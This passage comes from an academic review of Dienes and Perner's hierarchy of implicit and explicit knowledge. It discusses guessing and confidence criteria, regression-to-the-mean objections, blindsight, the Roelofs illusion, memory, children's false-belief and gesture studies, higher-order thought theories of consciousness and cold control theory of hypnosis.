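They therefore looked only at answers that people had both called guesses and given exactly 50% confidence. These were also right 57% of the time. Across all answers labelled "guess", people were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, though we would expect a difference if they were expressing small but accurate hunches. Both findings make the cautious-labelling explanation less likely, but neither is decisive. The result for guesses given 50% confidence was only just significant, and confidence varied little within the "guess" label, so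 a weak relationship would have been hard to detect.

One alternative is to have people bet on their answers. They have a reason to bet high whenever they think they know, whatever they mean by "guess". But people who dislike losing money may bet low even when they have some confidence. No-loss gambling avoids this by letting people choose between winning a prize if their answer is right and entering a random draw with a 50% chance of winning it. They lose nothing either way. Anyone who thinks their answer is even slightly more likely than not to be right should rely on it, however cautious they are. If people choose the draw and their answers are still right more than half the time, they seem not to represent what they know.

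Another way to account for caution is to use a statistical measure called meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime"). In this task, d′ measures how well people distinguish grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, separately from any tendency to say "grammatical". Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that would best explain how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, assuming that their confidence is based on the same information as their answers. If meta-d′ equals d′, people's confidence reflects all of that information. If meta-d′ is zero, their confidence gives no indication of which answers are right, as in Carla's case.

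In principle, where people set their threshold for "confident" doesn't affect their meta-d′, so meta-d′ is a better way to apply the zero-correlation criterion. It doesn't help with the guessing criterion, because it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not whether a particular answer was a pure guess.

Some critics reject subjective measures, arguing that the results depend on each person's theory of what counts as knowing. They think experimenters should instead test whether people can pick the right answer when forced to choose. Dienes and Perner reply that people's theories about their own mental states are part of what the experiment is meant to study.

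This seems right for the question of whether people represent that they know. Forced choice can't answer it, because a person can choose correctly using a state that doesn't represent that they know, as a player in the naming game does. But the critics are right that a report can misdescribe what a person thinks, so it helps to have two reports of the same answer, or a bet.

### Regression to the mean

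Many studies of unconscious processes measure awareness, select the people or answers with low awareness scores, and then check whether performance is still above chance. Another objection, made by Shanks (2016) in *Regressive research*, is that this way of selecting data can produce apparent evidence of unconscious processes where there are none.

The problem is regression to the mean. Any measurement includes some random error, and the people with the lowest scores tend to be those whose errors pushed their scores down. If the researcher measured them again, they would on average score closer to the rest of the group.

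*The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, which Shanks co-wrote, gives a simulated example. Fifty people take a test of awareness on which chance is 50%. Their true scores average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, but the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. A researcher who selected the people who scored below chance would get 18, including 14 whose true scores were above chance. If these 18 people did well on a performance test, the researcher would wrongly conclude that they did so without awareness.

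The size of the bias depends on the test's reliability, r, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people:

true average of the selected people = group average − r × (group average − their measured average)

In the example, r is 10² divided by (10² + 20²), or 0.2. If the selected people averaged 42% on the test, their expected true average would be 60 − 0.2 × (60 − 42), or about 56%. With a perfectly reliable test, r would be 1 and there would be no bias.

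Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021) reply in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* that Shanks overestimated the effect. According to the response that Shanks co-wrote, they argue that the effect should be a minor concern when awareness and performance are uncorrelated. The response answers that the bias is in the measurement of awareness, so it can arise whether or not the two are correlated. The formula supports this, since it doesn't include performance, but it also shows that the bias could be small in a study with a reliable enough measure of awareness.

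The guessing criterion selects answers instead of people, but the same problem can arise. People who carelessly mark confident answers as guesses will appear more accurate when guessing. If real guesses were right 50% of the time and mislabelled confident answers 75% of the time, 28% of the "guesses" would have to be mislabelled to explain the 57% accuracy that Dienes and Scott found.

That is a lot, though people did use the scales inconsistently. On average, they had labelled 11% of their 50%-confidence answers "intuition", which by definition meant having some confidence. The answers that people marked as guesses on both scales are a better test, because carelessness would have had to affect both marks. But people made the two marks within moments of each other, so one mistake could have led to the other.

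If someone really thinks "I'm guessing" when they answer and feels more confident a moment later, the first report was correct, so the change is not measurement error in the same sense. Dienes and Perner are concerned with whether people represent their knowledge as knowledge when they use it, and this can change from one moment to the next.

The zero-correlation criterion uses all of a person's answers, so it avoids the selection problem, but it depends on finding no correlation. Shanks cites a study that reported a correlation of only 0.14 between awareness and performance, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.62. The true correlation could therefore have been substantial. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks combined 67 experiments on a visual search task in which people learn repeated layouts. None of the experiments had found significant awareness on its own, but together they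 showed a small, reliable amount.

The same thing could happen in grammar learning. In Dienes and Scott's second experiment, average confidence was 69% for right answers and 66% for wrong ones. This difference was highly significant with 80 people, but an experiment with far fewer could have missed it and found no relationship between confidence and accuracy. Chan's result and others like it would be more convincing if they showed that any relationship was too small to matter.

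Above-chance guessing therefore seems the more secure of the two findings. It has appeared in several experiments and still appears under Dienes and Scott's stricter definition of a guess, but the effect is small and could still partly reflect mislabelling. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* notes that, with few exceptions, researchers have given very little attention to whether such methods are adequate.

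### Does practice make the knowledge explicit?

Allwood, Granhag and Johansson's results seem to count against both criteria. In their first experiment, which had a typical amount of training and testing, people did better than chance when they said they were guessing, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second, people had more practice. Their confidence matched their accuracy well, and they did no better than chance when they said they were guessing. Dienes and Perner point out that the experiments also used different grammars, so practice may not fully explain the difference.

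Allwood and his colleagues still felt that people's knowledge was fundamentally the same in both experiments. Dienes and Perner offer two explanations. People may have learned to infer what they know from their own behaviour, for example by taking a quick answer as a sign that they probably knew it. Or they may have come to represent their judgment knowledge directly as knowledge while the structural knowledge behind it remained implicit, as it does for a native speaker judging most sentences.

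If the second explanation is right, practice should turn guesses into intuitions. Dienes and Scott tested this in their first experiment and found no drop in the proportion of guesses between the first and second round of test strings. But people sorted strings for only about a hundred trials and weren't told whether they were right. That is very little practice compared with the years it takes to learn a language.

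### What people have learned

Neither criterion applies directly to the rules. If someone doesn't represent their judgment as knowledge, the structural knowledge behind it is probably implicit too. But if they do, the structural knowledge could be explicit or implicit. The commentators Marescaux and Chambres argued that we can't infer the status of the knowledge behind an answer from a person's confidence in it, and that several different learning processes could produce the same answers. A person might have stored whole strings, letter pairs or general rules.

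Perner and Dienes accept this and reply that everyone who studies implicit learning has the same problem, whether or not they adopt the hierarchy. That is true, but the problem still limits what Dienes and Scott's labels can show. Someone who cites a rule may have made it up to explain an answer that came from familiar letter pairs. Someone who reports an intuition may have used a memory that seemed too vague to mention. The labels show what people believe about the basis of their answers, and the differences in errors and in the effects of distraction suggest that these beliefs are right often enough to be useful.

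Dienes and Perner describe a direct test in which an experimenter would show people each rule they had learned and ask whether they knew it and how confident they were. Dienes and Perner think no one can yet run this test, because an experimenter can never be quite sure which rules a person has learned.

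## Do perception, memory and child development show the same levels?

Experiments on perception and memory avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the fact that people could know, for example that the word "butter" has just appeared on a screen, or that it was on a list an hour ago. Different tests can then show how much of that fact people represent. Dienes and Perner think that such tests, and similar ones with children, reveal gaps at several levels of their hierarchy, whereas the grammar experiments mostly concern the top level.

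### A word that people don't see

Suppose an experimenter flashes the word "butter" so briefly that people say they saw nothing. The experimenter can then test them directly, by asking which word was shown, or indirectly, by asking them to name a milk product without mentioning the flash. Dienes and Perner note that people name butter more often after the flash than without it, although they don't give it as the answer to the direct question.

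Dienes and Perner suggest that after the flash, people represent the property "butter" but not anything that has it. This makes "butter" more likely to come to mind when they think of milk products. But the direct question is about a particular event, and they don't represent any word as having appeared. People do better on the direct test if the experimenter tells them to guess, because they can then say whatever comes to mind, as they would in an indirect test.

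A simpler explanation is that people register the whole fact, but too weakly to report it, and that indirect tests are more sensitive. In an experiment published in 1994, Debner and Jacoby flashed a word, showed people its first few letters, and asked them to complete the letters with any *other* word. After very short flashes, people used the flashed word more often than they would have without the flash. The word influenced them, but they couldn't identify it as the one to avoid. This fits Dienes and Perner's account well, though people may still have registered the whole fact too weakly to use it.

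The commentators Tzelgov, Ganor and Yehene argued that people can be conscious of a word even if they represent only the property. They relied on the Stroop effect, in which a word such as "blue" slows people down when they have to name a different colour. In a 1997 study, Tzelgov and colleagues flashed one of eight words for varying lengths of time. The words had this effect only when people could pick out the right one more often than by chance. Perner and Dienes reply, much as they did to Westerberg and Marsolek, that people can pick the word using the property alone and only afterwards infer that it was on the screen. An experimenter therefore has to ask people both whether they saw a word and which word it was.

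### Guessing in blindsight

Some people with damage to the brain's main visual area say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet respond correctly to things there. Psychologists call this blindsight. If an experimenter shows such a patient a square or a circle in the blind area, the patient can reliably say which it is. Dienes and Perner see no evidence that the patient represents more than "square" or "circle".

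In 1993 the psychologist Anthony Marcel reported experiments with a blindsight patient known as G.Y., who signalled whether a light had come on by blinking, pressing a button or speaking. On a single trial, G.Y. could signal "yes" in one way and "no" in another. He was also more accurate when asked to guess than when asked to report what he saw.

Guessing may only have made G.Y. less cautious. Suppose a light comes on in 100 of 200 trials, and a cautious patient says "yes" on 20 of those 100 and on 2 of the trials without a light. If the patient became more willing to say "yes" on the same evidence, standard signal detection theory predicts about 50 correct detections and 11 false alarms. The share of correct answers would rise from 59% to about 70%, although the patient could distinguish the two kinds of trial no better than before. But if the patient made 50 correct detections and still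 only 2 false alarms, the patient would have to be using better evidence.

The 1999 article treats G.Y.'s improvement as a real gain of this second sort. According to the article, a patient told to report is being asked for a fact, that a light came on, while a patient told to guess can use the bare property "light". If the patient uses different representations under the two instructions, accuracy can differ between them. A patient who only changed the threshold for saying "yes" would be using the same representation both times.

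G.Y. is a single patient, but these results support Dienes and Perner's lowest level better than the flashed words do. A weak record of the whole fact would make all his answers less reliable, but it wouldn't explain why he could distinguish the trials better when he guessed.

### The dot and the frame

Dienes and Perner also looked for their levels in people with normal vision. The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman showed people a dot inside a large frame in a dark room. If the frame was off to the left, people said the dot was further to the right than it was, an error called the induced Roelofs effect. But they were accurate if they pointed to the dot straight away or struck a lever. When they had to wait four seconds before pointing, they made the same mistake as in their spoken answers.

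Many researchers took this as evidence for two visual systems, one that produces our experience of the world and another that guides movement. Dienes and Perner proposed that the movement system represents where to reach without attributing the location to a particular object. Its representations might also last too briefly for the brain to add anything to them. On this view, someone who has to wait must rely on the other system, which the illusion affects.

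This led to the prediction that the illusion would return if a person had to hit one of two dots. The response would then depend on which dot is which, and the movement system shouldn't be able to handle that by itself. Bridgeman ran the test, and people still hit the correct dot accurately.

Perner and Dienes accept that the movement system may represent individual objects and attribute locations to them, without marking any of this as fact. They also offer an explanation that saves their original view, one that Bridgeman and Huemer had given in 1998. The perceptual system might choose the dot and then direct the movement system to a region of space. If there is only one dot in that region, the movement system doesn't need to represent which dot it is. This is possible, but if it is right, the two-dot test could not have shown whether the movement system represents individual objects. A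 better test would use dots that cross paths, so that a region wouldn't be enough to pick out the target.

The illusion itself also has a different explanation. Dassonville and Bala (2004), in *Perception, Action, and Roelofs Effect*, repeated the main results using eye movements instead of pointing. They put the frame 5° to the left or right of centre and had people compare the dot with five positions memorised earlier. They then added one task in which people looked towards one of the memorised positions and another in which they looked straight ahead. The table gives the difference between responses with the frame on the left and on the right. Positive numbers mean that responses shifted away from the frame, and negative numbers mean that they shifted towards it.

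| Task | Immediate response | After 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| say which memorised position matches the dot | 1.47° | 1.37° |
| look at the dot | −0.01° | 0.60° |
| look at a memorised position | −1.61° | −0.87° |
| look straight ahead | −1.08° | −0.56° |

The last row suggests what is going on. In a dark room, the frame is the only large thing in view, and it pulls people's sense of "straight ahead" towards it. Suppose the frame is on the left and the dot is exactly in front of the person:

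1. The person's sense of straight ahead moves slightly to the left, so the dot seems to be slightly to the right.
2. The memorised positions move left too, because the person remembers them in relation to straight ahead. The dot therefore matches a position too far to the right, and the spoken answer is wrong.
3. To look at the dot, the person aims slightly to the right of what feels like straight ahead. Since that feeling is off to the left by the same amount, the two errors cancel and the eyes land on the dot.
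4. During a delay, the sense of straight ahead drifts back towards the true centre and takes the remembered dot with it. The eyes then land too far to the right.

The numbers fit this explanation closely. The shift in the memorised positions predicts an error of 1.61° in the spoken answers, not significantly different from the 1.47° people showed. The delay should increase the error in looking at the dot by 0.52° to 0.74°, and the actual increase was 0.61°.

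So one distorted sense of direction can produce both the wrong answer and the accurate movement, and the experiment gives no reason to think the movement depends on a less explicit representation. In *Spatial task context makes short-latency reaches prone to induced Roelofs illusion*, Taghizadeh and Gail (2014) found that even quick reaches can show the illusion if the task changes. This removes the illusion as evidence for Dienes and Perner's claim that vision can guide action without attributing a location to an object. It doesn't refute the theory of two visual systems, which also rests on anatomy and on studies of patients with brain damage.

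### Four ways to remember a word

The contrast between direct and indirect tests also applies to memory. Someone studies a list that includes "butter" and later has to name a milk product (an indirect test) or say which words were on the list (a direct test). The 1999 article describes a series of memories, from a bare property to the thought that one experienced the event:

| What the person represents | How it shows |
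|---|---|
| "butter" | the word comes to mind more easily |
| "'butter' was on the list" | the person can use this as a fact about the past |
| "I know that 'butter' was on the list" | the person gives a "know" response |
| "I know it because I experienced it" | the person gives a "remember" response |

"Remember" and "know" are standard labels in memory experiments. After studying a list of words, people say "remember" if they can recall seeing a word, and "know" if they are sure it was on the list but can't recall seeing it. Someone could also know that a word was on the list because a friend told them, so the last two rows differ in where the person thinks the knowledge came from.

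The commentator Neil Mulligan doubted that experiments could establish four separate states, since even "know" and "remember" may just be two levels of confidence in a single kind of memory. Perner and Dienes answered that the papers he cited endorse the distinction and question only some of the evidence for it. They also appealed to introspection, saying that everyone knows the difference between reliving an event and merely finding something familiar.

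That supports the last two rows. The second row remains a problem because the memory tests that Dienes and Perner discuss don't distinguish someone who infers "I know" only when asked from someone who already represented the knowledge as their own.

Perner and Dienes raise a related difficulty for ACT-R, a computer model of human thought that several commentators recommended. ACT-R stores memories in units called chunks, and one chunk might connect the word "hare" with the list. Perner and Dienes ask whether this chunk represents the statement "the list has 'hare' in it" or only a complex property, "list with 'hare' in it". The same question applies to people. Someone who picks "hare" from a set of words may have a record of the fact that it was on the list, or seeing the word may only reactivate the property of having been on the list.

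### When the direct test is easier

If each level includes the ones below it, a person who can pass the direct test should have everything the indirect test requires. The psychologist Yonatan Goshen-Gottstein pointed to a patient who seemed to contradict this, described by Gabrieli and colleagues in 1995. The patient had damage to the right occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, and performed normally on direct memory tests but poorly on indirect ones.

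Perner and Dienes reply that the patient had trouble with only one kind of indirect test. Earlier words still influenced the patient's later responses when the task depended on a word's sound or meaning, but not when it depended on the word's appearance. The direct test asked which words had been on the list, which people can know without remembering how the words looked. The two tests therefore relied on different facts, and the hierarchy orders only representations of the *same* fact.

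This answer is convincing for this patient, since the normal results with sound and meaning support it. But it makes the hierarchy harder to test. Whenever someone passes a direct test and fails an indirect one, a defender of the hierarchy can look for a difference in the facts involved. To avoid this, researchers would need to show beforehand that both tests use the same information.

Goshen-Gottstein's other main objection came from healthy people. In 1982, Tulving, Schacter and Stark found that recognising a word from a list was statistically independent of being able to complete a fragment of it. For example, suppose someone studies 100 words, later recognises 60, and can complete the fragments of 40. If the two are independent, we would expect the following:

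| | Completes the fragment | Doesn't complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the word | 24 | 36 |
| Doesn't recognise the word | 16 | 24 |

The person completes 40% of the fragments in both rows. Goshen-Gottstein argued that if recognition included everything that helps with fragments, the percentage should be higher for recognised words.

Perner and Dienes answer that independence is puzzling on any theory. Even if the brain has two memory systems, we still have to explain why the indirect test doesn't use what the explicit system has stored. They suggest that each test retrieves its information separately, whether from one store or two. In 1998, Anderson and colleagues showed that ACT-R can produce independence with a single store. One chunk records that the word was on the list and another links the word to its spelling, and the model can retrieve either without the other.

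The simulation shows that independence is compatible with the hierarchy. But if recognition and fragment completion depend on different chunks, the gap between them doesn't reflect more and less explicit representations of the same fact. Memory experiments of this kind then can't provide much evidence for the hierarchy, even though they don't count against it.

Perner and Dienes also distinguish explicitness from detail, whereas Mulligan assumed that making a representation more explicit means making it richer. Mulligan pointed out that thinking about a word's meaning during study improves later performance on indirect tests that depend on meaning, but not on those that depend on appearance. Perner and Dienes say that a person could represent many details of "butter", including its meaning and typeface, without attributing any of them to a word on a list. Conversely, someone could remember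 only that *some* word was on the list.

### The elephant and the truck

In *A developmental theory of implicit and explicit knowledge?* (1999), the developmental psychologists Poulin-Dubois and Rakison complained that Dienes and Perner's 1999 article didn't connect its levels with how children's minds change in their first years. They thought the developmental evidence showed no more than the usual two levels. Perner and Dienes responded with a proposal about infants that they called "very speculative".

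Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, and a 1986 experiment by Spelke and Kestenbaum relied on this. Infants saw an object go behind a screen on the left. Nothing crossed the gap between the screens, and then an object came out from behind a screen on the right. By four and a half months, infants looked longer when the experimenters then revealed one object than when they revealed two. They seem to have worked out that a single object would have had to cross the gap.

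Xu and Carey (1996) hid two very different toys behind one screen. A blue rubber elephant came out on one side and went back, and then a red truck came out on the other. Adults conclude that there are two toys, but infants didn't until they were about twelve months old.

Perner and Dienes suggest that the younger infants represent an individual, which they identify by its continuous path, and also represent "elephant" and "truck". But the infants don't link these properties to the individual, so they never reach the contradiction "it is an elephant and it is a truck", which would force them to conclude that there are two toys. This corresponds to the device with active "cat" and "left" states but no link between them.

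If this is right, it shows a missing link without relying on what people say about their knowledge. Neither the word experiments nor blindsight can do this. However, the younger infants might link both properties to the toy but not know that elephants don't turn into trucks. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that infants of this age fail to connect an object with its properties even when the task doesn't require knowing which changes are possible.

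### Looking in one place and pointing to another

The best-known evidence about children concerns false beliefs. In a 1994 study by Clements and Perner, children heard a story about a character who puts an object in place A. While the character is away, someone moves the object to place B. The character doesn't know this, so will come back at A. Most children of about three looked towards A while they waited for the character, but pointed to B when the experimenter asked where the character would appear.

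Clements and Perner concluded that these children had an implicit understanding of the false belief, which guided their eyes before they could use it to answer a question. The commentators Sabbagh and Clegg suggested that the children might fully understand the belief but be unable to stop themselves from indicating where the object really was. Perner and Dienes similarly suggest that the children might point to B to help the character find the object.

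There was some support for this idea, because children who are better at suppressing habitual responses also do better on false-belief questions. But Perner and Dienes give two reasons to doubt that it explains the gap:

- In a follow-up study, children had to move a mat to the place where the character would arrive. Those who moved it spontaneously chose A as often as they looked there. Those who hesitated chose A less often. If the problem were self-control, hasty children should do worse.
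- In another version of the task, children watch the character search in the wrong place and have to explain why. Success on this version is just as strongly related to self-control, although children presumably have no habit of giving wrong explanations that they would need to suppress.

The commentator Ted Ruffman and his colleagues also measured how confident the children were. Children gave no probability to the place where they had just looked, whereas a cautious child with a slight hunch would have given it some. If the children had represented "the character will come back at A" as a fact, they should have been able to infer, when asked, that they knew it. Their answers therefore suggest that they hadn't represented it as a fact. These answers are more informative than an adult's guess in a grammar experiment, but only if the children's eye movements showed knowledge of the belief.

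### Do the looking results replicate?

Later researchers removed the story and the question, and tested much younger children. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra showed 25-month-olds films in which an agent watched a puppet put a ball into one of two boxes. Each box had a window above it, and the agent reached through one of the windows after a light and a sound. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* reports that the original study tested 20 infants, 10 in each of two conditions. When the agent had a false belief about the ball, most infants looked at the window that the agent would use if acting on that belief. Many psychologists cited the study as evidence that infants keep track of what other people believe.

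Since then, a growing number of research groups have tried and failed to repeat such findings with toddlers, older children and adults. Results from other tests based on looking have also failed to replicate. This led to a large project by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. The researchers began by testing something simpler than false belief, namely whether people look ahead differently when an agent knows where something is than when the agent doesn't.

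Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report results for 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The adults' eye movements differed clearly depending on whether the agent knew or didn't know, but the toddlers' did not. In pilot studies, toddlers had looked ahead to where an agent's goal would take it, so the method could detect some expectations at this age. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the toddlers lacked the understanding or just didn't show it in this task.

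These results greatly weaken the claim that where two-year-olds look shows an early understanding of belief. The study, with 521 toddlers, was also far larger than the one that made the claim famous. The results don't directly refute Clements and Perner, because the ManyBabies toddlers were younger, watched films without a story, and saw no agent with a false belief. But Clements and Perner's interpretation depends on anticipatory looking being a good sign of what a child understands about other minds, and that assumption now needs separate evidence. Their finding that children look at one place but answer with the other is harder to dismiss as noise, because random looking wouldn't favour A.

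Other methods have given more positive results. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) found that children as young as 27 months distinguished "know" from "think" in where they looked, favoring the more certain "know". Children don't distinguish such verbs in conversation until about age four or five. The distinction therefore appears in children's looking before it appears in their answers, but the test concerns words for attitudes, and a child could pass it by connecting "know" with a more reliable speaker.

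*Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) argues that most experiments show a stranger looking for an object, which gives toddlers little reason to care what anyone believes. Beliefs matter more when someone helps or harms another person. For example, throwing away a bag with somebody's lunch in it is cruel if you know the lunch is there, but an honest mistake if you think the bag is empty. Woo instead studied which agents toddlers preferred, and found evidence that toddlers take agents' false beliefs into account. If this result holds up, toddlers may have the understanding that the looking studies tried to measure, but it wouldn't show that anticipatory looking measures that understanding well.

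### What children's hands add

Children also use gestures to express knowledge that they leave out of their speech. Suppose a child has to fill the gap in 4 + 5 + 3 = __ + 3. The child might say that they added up all the numbers, while pointing to the 4 and the 5 with two fingers, as if grouping them. Adding only those two numbers gives the right answer, 9.

The psychologists Susan Goldin-Meadow and Martha Alibali argue in their commentary that such gestures are more explicit than the eye movements in the false-belief task. In their view, the child attributes the procedure to the problem in front of them but doesn't represent it as a fact. Children rate solutions that fit their gestures as more reliable than solutions that fit procedures they haven't expressed at all. Perner and Dienes agree that the gestures are more explicit, but they take the ratings to show that children have some awareness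 that the procedure is right, and therefore represent it as a fact.

Neither the children in Ruffman's study who looked to A nor the children who grouped the numbers put their knowledge into words. But when asked, the children who looked to A gave that knowledge no credence, while those who grouped the numbers gave it some. If "implicit" just meant "not expressed in speech", psychologists would miss this difference.

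Alibali and Koedinger proposed that strength could explain the gestures. In their ACT-R account, a weakly active chunk may be enough to trigger a simple, practised gesture but not a complex sentence. Perner and Dienes object that children hardly get more practice at gesturing algebra than at talking about it. They also see a problem with letting high activation mean "this is a fact". A person can consider a very well-practised procedure unreliable, and the model would then have to treat it as both strong and not a fact.

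Their second objection also applies to the flashed words. Strength can explain why people pass an easy test and fail a hard one, but not how someone can use information fluently and still reject it. The three-year-olds who looked to A but gave it no chance of being right may be such a case, if the finding is reliable.

### Are these the same levels?

The commentator David Noelle suggested that implicit and explicit learning differ because they use different brain systems, not because people have different attitudes to what they know. Perner and Dienes accept that different systems are often involved, but say this doesn't explain why we call one system's knowledge implicit and the other's explicit. They also point out that vision and the understanding of beliefs rely on quite different parts of the brain yet show similar gaps between implicit and explicit knowledge, and that a theory about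 what people represent can explain this similarity.

The main similarity between the gaps is that people act on information they can't report. A two-way division between implicit and explicit knowledge would also predict this. Supporting the hierarchy specifically requires evidence of a difference *within* implicit or explicit knowledge, which the three fields provide to different degrees.

In perception, blindsight and flashed words support a level at which people represent only a property. There is no comparable evidence for separating the middle levels, because Bridgeman's two-dot result went against the prediction and the illusion now has another explanation. Memory research supports a distinction near the top, between knowing that something happened and remembering the experience of it, but it offers no clear case in which people represent a past fact without also representing that they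 know it.

The evidence about children comes closest to the middle of the hierarchy. Infants' responses to the elephant and the truck may show that they represent properties without linking them to an object. The difference between children's gestures and their eye movements may show knowledge with and without a marker for fact. Both findings are less secure than those from perception and memory. The infant finding has a plausible alternative explanation. The gesture and eye-movement comparison is between children doing mathematics and younger children listening to a story, so the difference in confidence could come from their age or the task.

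## Is fully explicit knowledge conscious knowledge?

Blindsight patients act on information they don't think they have, so it is natural to call their knowledge unconscious. To explain when knowledge is conscious, Dienes and Perner rely mainly on a theory by the philosopher David Rosenthal.

### Thoughts about one's own mental states

Rosenthal observes that it would be odd to say that someone consciously sees a word but isn't conscious of seeing it. He concludes from this that a mental state is conscious when the person in it is conscious of being in it, which happens when they have a thought about that state. Philosophers call such a thought a higher-order thought. For example, if someone sees the word "butter" and thinks "I see that the word is 'butter'", their seeing is conscious.

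The higher-order thought doesn't have to be conscious itself. It becomes conscious only if the person has a further thought about it, such as "I am aware that I am seeing the word". Rosenthal thinks people have these further thoughts only occasionally, when they introspect, so the theory doesn't require an endless series of them.

The British philosopher Peter Carruthers requires only that higher-order thoughts be possible. In his version, a state is conscious if it is available for the person to think about and they could then think about that thought. Someone absorbed in a novel may have no thoughts about seeing the page. Carruthers can still count their seeing as conscious, but Rosenthal can do so only if a higher-order thought accompanies it.

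The thought "I see that the word is 'butter'" is at the top of Dienes and Perner's hierarchy. If Rosenthal is right, people know a fact consciously only when they actually represent the attitude and the knower as well as the fact. If Carruthers is right, the attitude and the knower can stay implicit, as long as the person could make them explicit.

The claim that conscious knowledge has to be fully explicit is weaker than the claim that fully explicit knowledge is always conscious. Perner and Dienes support the weaker claim by saying they can't think of a case where someone is conscious of a fact but can't specify the mental state, such as seeing or remembering, through which they are aware of it. The commentators Zelazo and Frye found this observation almost tautological but were not convinced by the general principle Perner and Dienes drew from it.

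The observation is about what people *can* specify, so it supports Carruthers's version at least as well as Rosenthal's. To explain it on Rosenthal's version, Dienes and Perner add the assumption that whatever mechanism produces thoughts about seeing can also produce thoughts about those thoughts. This is plausible, but Carruthers's definition already includes it.

### When the thought comes from an inference

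Suppose an experimenter flashes the word "butter" and asks someone to guess it. They think, "I didn't see anything, but 'butter' comes to mind easily, so I must have seen it." They represent the fact, the attitude of seeing and themselves, and they are right about all three, even though they didn't consciously see the word.

In Dienes and Perner's example, a driver swerves, wonders why, and concludes that they must have seen a truck. This inference doesn't make the seeing conscious. Similarly, a blindsight patient may infer that they must be seeing something because the experimenter says their answers are correct. Rosenthal excludes such cases by requiring that the higher-order thought not seem to rest on an inference. Because of such cases, Dienes and Perner say only that full explicitness is "almost" enough for consciousness, which gives up the strong claim in its simple form.

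The thought may still result from an inference that the person doesn't notice, so the ascent routine can produce conscious knowledge.

Dienes and Perner apply the same condition to memory, using a case from the philosopher Jérôme Dokic. Someone believes they experienced an event in childhood but wonders whether they only heard about it. Their parents assure them nobody could have told them about it, so they conclude that they remember it. They don't seem to be really remembering the experience. But if they later forgot the conversation, and the thought "I remember experiencing this" came to them directly, they would experience it as a memory, even if the event had never happened.

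The condition seems to fail for ordinary knowledge, because people often support "I know that" with reasons they are conscious of. Dienes and Perner reply that knowing is usually a long-term state, whereas the state that is conscious at a given moment is *thinking with conviction*. Someone who has worked out an answer can list their reasons for it, but doesn't need reasons to tell that they are convinced.

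By contrast, someone might pick the capital of a country, notice how quickly the answer came, and conclude that they must have known it. Their knowledge was unconscious because they inferred their conviction from their speed. Likewise, people's knowledge in a grammar experiment is unconscious if they consciously infer their confidence in this way, even when that confidence matches their accuracy.

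### Conscious as a guess

When someone in a grammar experiment says that a string follows the rules but calls the answer a guess, they have the higher-order thought "I am guessing that this string follows the rules." Their judgement is therefore conscious as a guess. If it is also attitude-implicit knowledge, it is unconscious as knowledge.

Dienes and Perner say the same about people who pick "butter" correctly when the experimenter makes them choose. Trying to guess makes the word conscious as a guess, but the seeing remains unconscious. Knowledge can also affect conscious experience through feelings. Someone may like a shape more because they have seen it before, without remembering it. They can consciously think "I like this shape" without being conscious of the earlier experience.

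Some critics would count a correct guess as conscious knowledge. Perner and Dienes say this is "almost just a terminological issue", because people who guess still don't represent themselves as knowing. That seems right, as long as experimenters report both whether people were conscious of an answer and which attitude they had towards it.

### Control with and without awareness

The 1999 article held that people can use knowledge voluntarily only if they represent an attitude explicitly. To act on purpose, people have to represent the action as something they intend, rather than something already happening. This requires them to mark factuality and represent the attitude of intending. If higher-order thoughts make states conscious, this would explain why voluntary control and consciousness usually go together.

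Kinoshita points out that conscious memories can come back unbidden, so an explicit attitude isn't enough for voluntary control, though it could still be necessary.

Perner's later work gave a reason to doubt that too. Suppose someone is driving from work to the supermarket, and the first part of the route is also their way home. If they stop thinking about the supermarket, they will probably drive home, because that is the action they associate most strongly with the road. To overcome the habit, they have to keep in mind an instruction such as "at the lights, turn left". The system must mark the turn as something that hasn't happened yet, so factuality has to be explicit, but the instruction doesn't have to include "I intend".

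The framework therefore implied that people could override their habits without being aware of intending to. Dienes and Perner report that this seemed so unlikely that Perner suggested redesigning the framework. They then decided that hypnosis provides examples of such unconscious intentions.

If "voluntary" means that a person represents themselves as intending the act, then voluntary acts need an explicit attitude by definition. But the more interesting claim about control, that people need an explicit attitude to override a habit, no longer holds.

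### Hypnosis

A hypnotist can suggest that someone forget the number 4. A responsive person who then counts their fingers will say "1, 2, 3, 5, 6" and won't know why the total is wrong. They have to suppress a strong habit to do this, yet they deny doing anything on purpose.

In *Executive control without conscious awareness*, Dienes and Perner explain this with their cold control theory. The person forms an intention, which is an instruction such as "don't say four", and carries it out in the ordinary way. But they lack an accurate higher-order thought about it, such as "I am intending not to say four", so the act feels as if it happens by itself.

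The theory helps explain why some suggestions are harder to follow than others. About 80% of people respond to simple suggestions about movement, such as that their hand is getting heavy and sinking, but only about 10% to 50% respond to suggestions that change what they perceive or remember. Someone whose hand is sinking can think "I am intending to lower my hand", as long as they don't become aware of that thought. But anyone who thinks "I am intending not to say four" is consciously thinking of four, so to forget the number they must avoid the thought altogether.

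If this is right, highly hypnotisable people shouldn't need to think consciously about the act. In a 1986 study, Zamansky and Clark suggested to people that their arm was rigid while asking them to imagine bending it. Highly hypnotisable people responded as well as when they imagined something that fitted the suggestion, but less hypnotisable people did much worse.

Cold control also implies that hypnosis gives people no new abilities. If hypnotic and deliberate acts differ only in whether people know that they intend them, people should be able to do deliberately whatever they can do under hypnosis. Palfi, Parris and colleagues (2020), in *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?*, tested this with the Stroop task. They analysed results from 48 highly suggestible people, who named the colours of words in three conditions: normally, after a hypnotic suggestion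 that the words would look like meaningless characters, and after a request to imagine this voluntarily.

The researchers measured how much longer people took when the word named a different colour than when it was a neutral word such as "ship". People also rated how much control they had over whether the words were meaningful.

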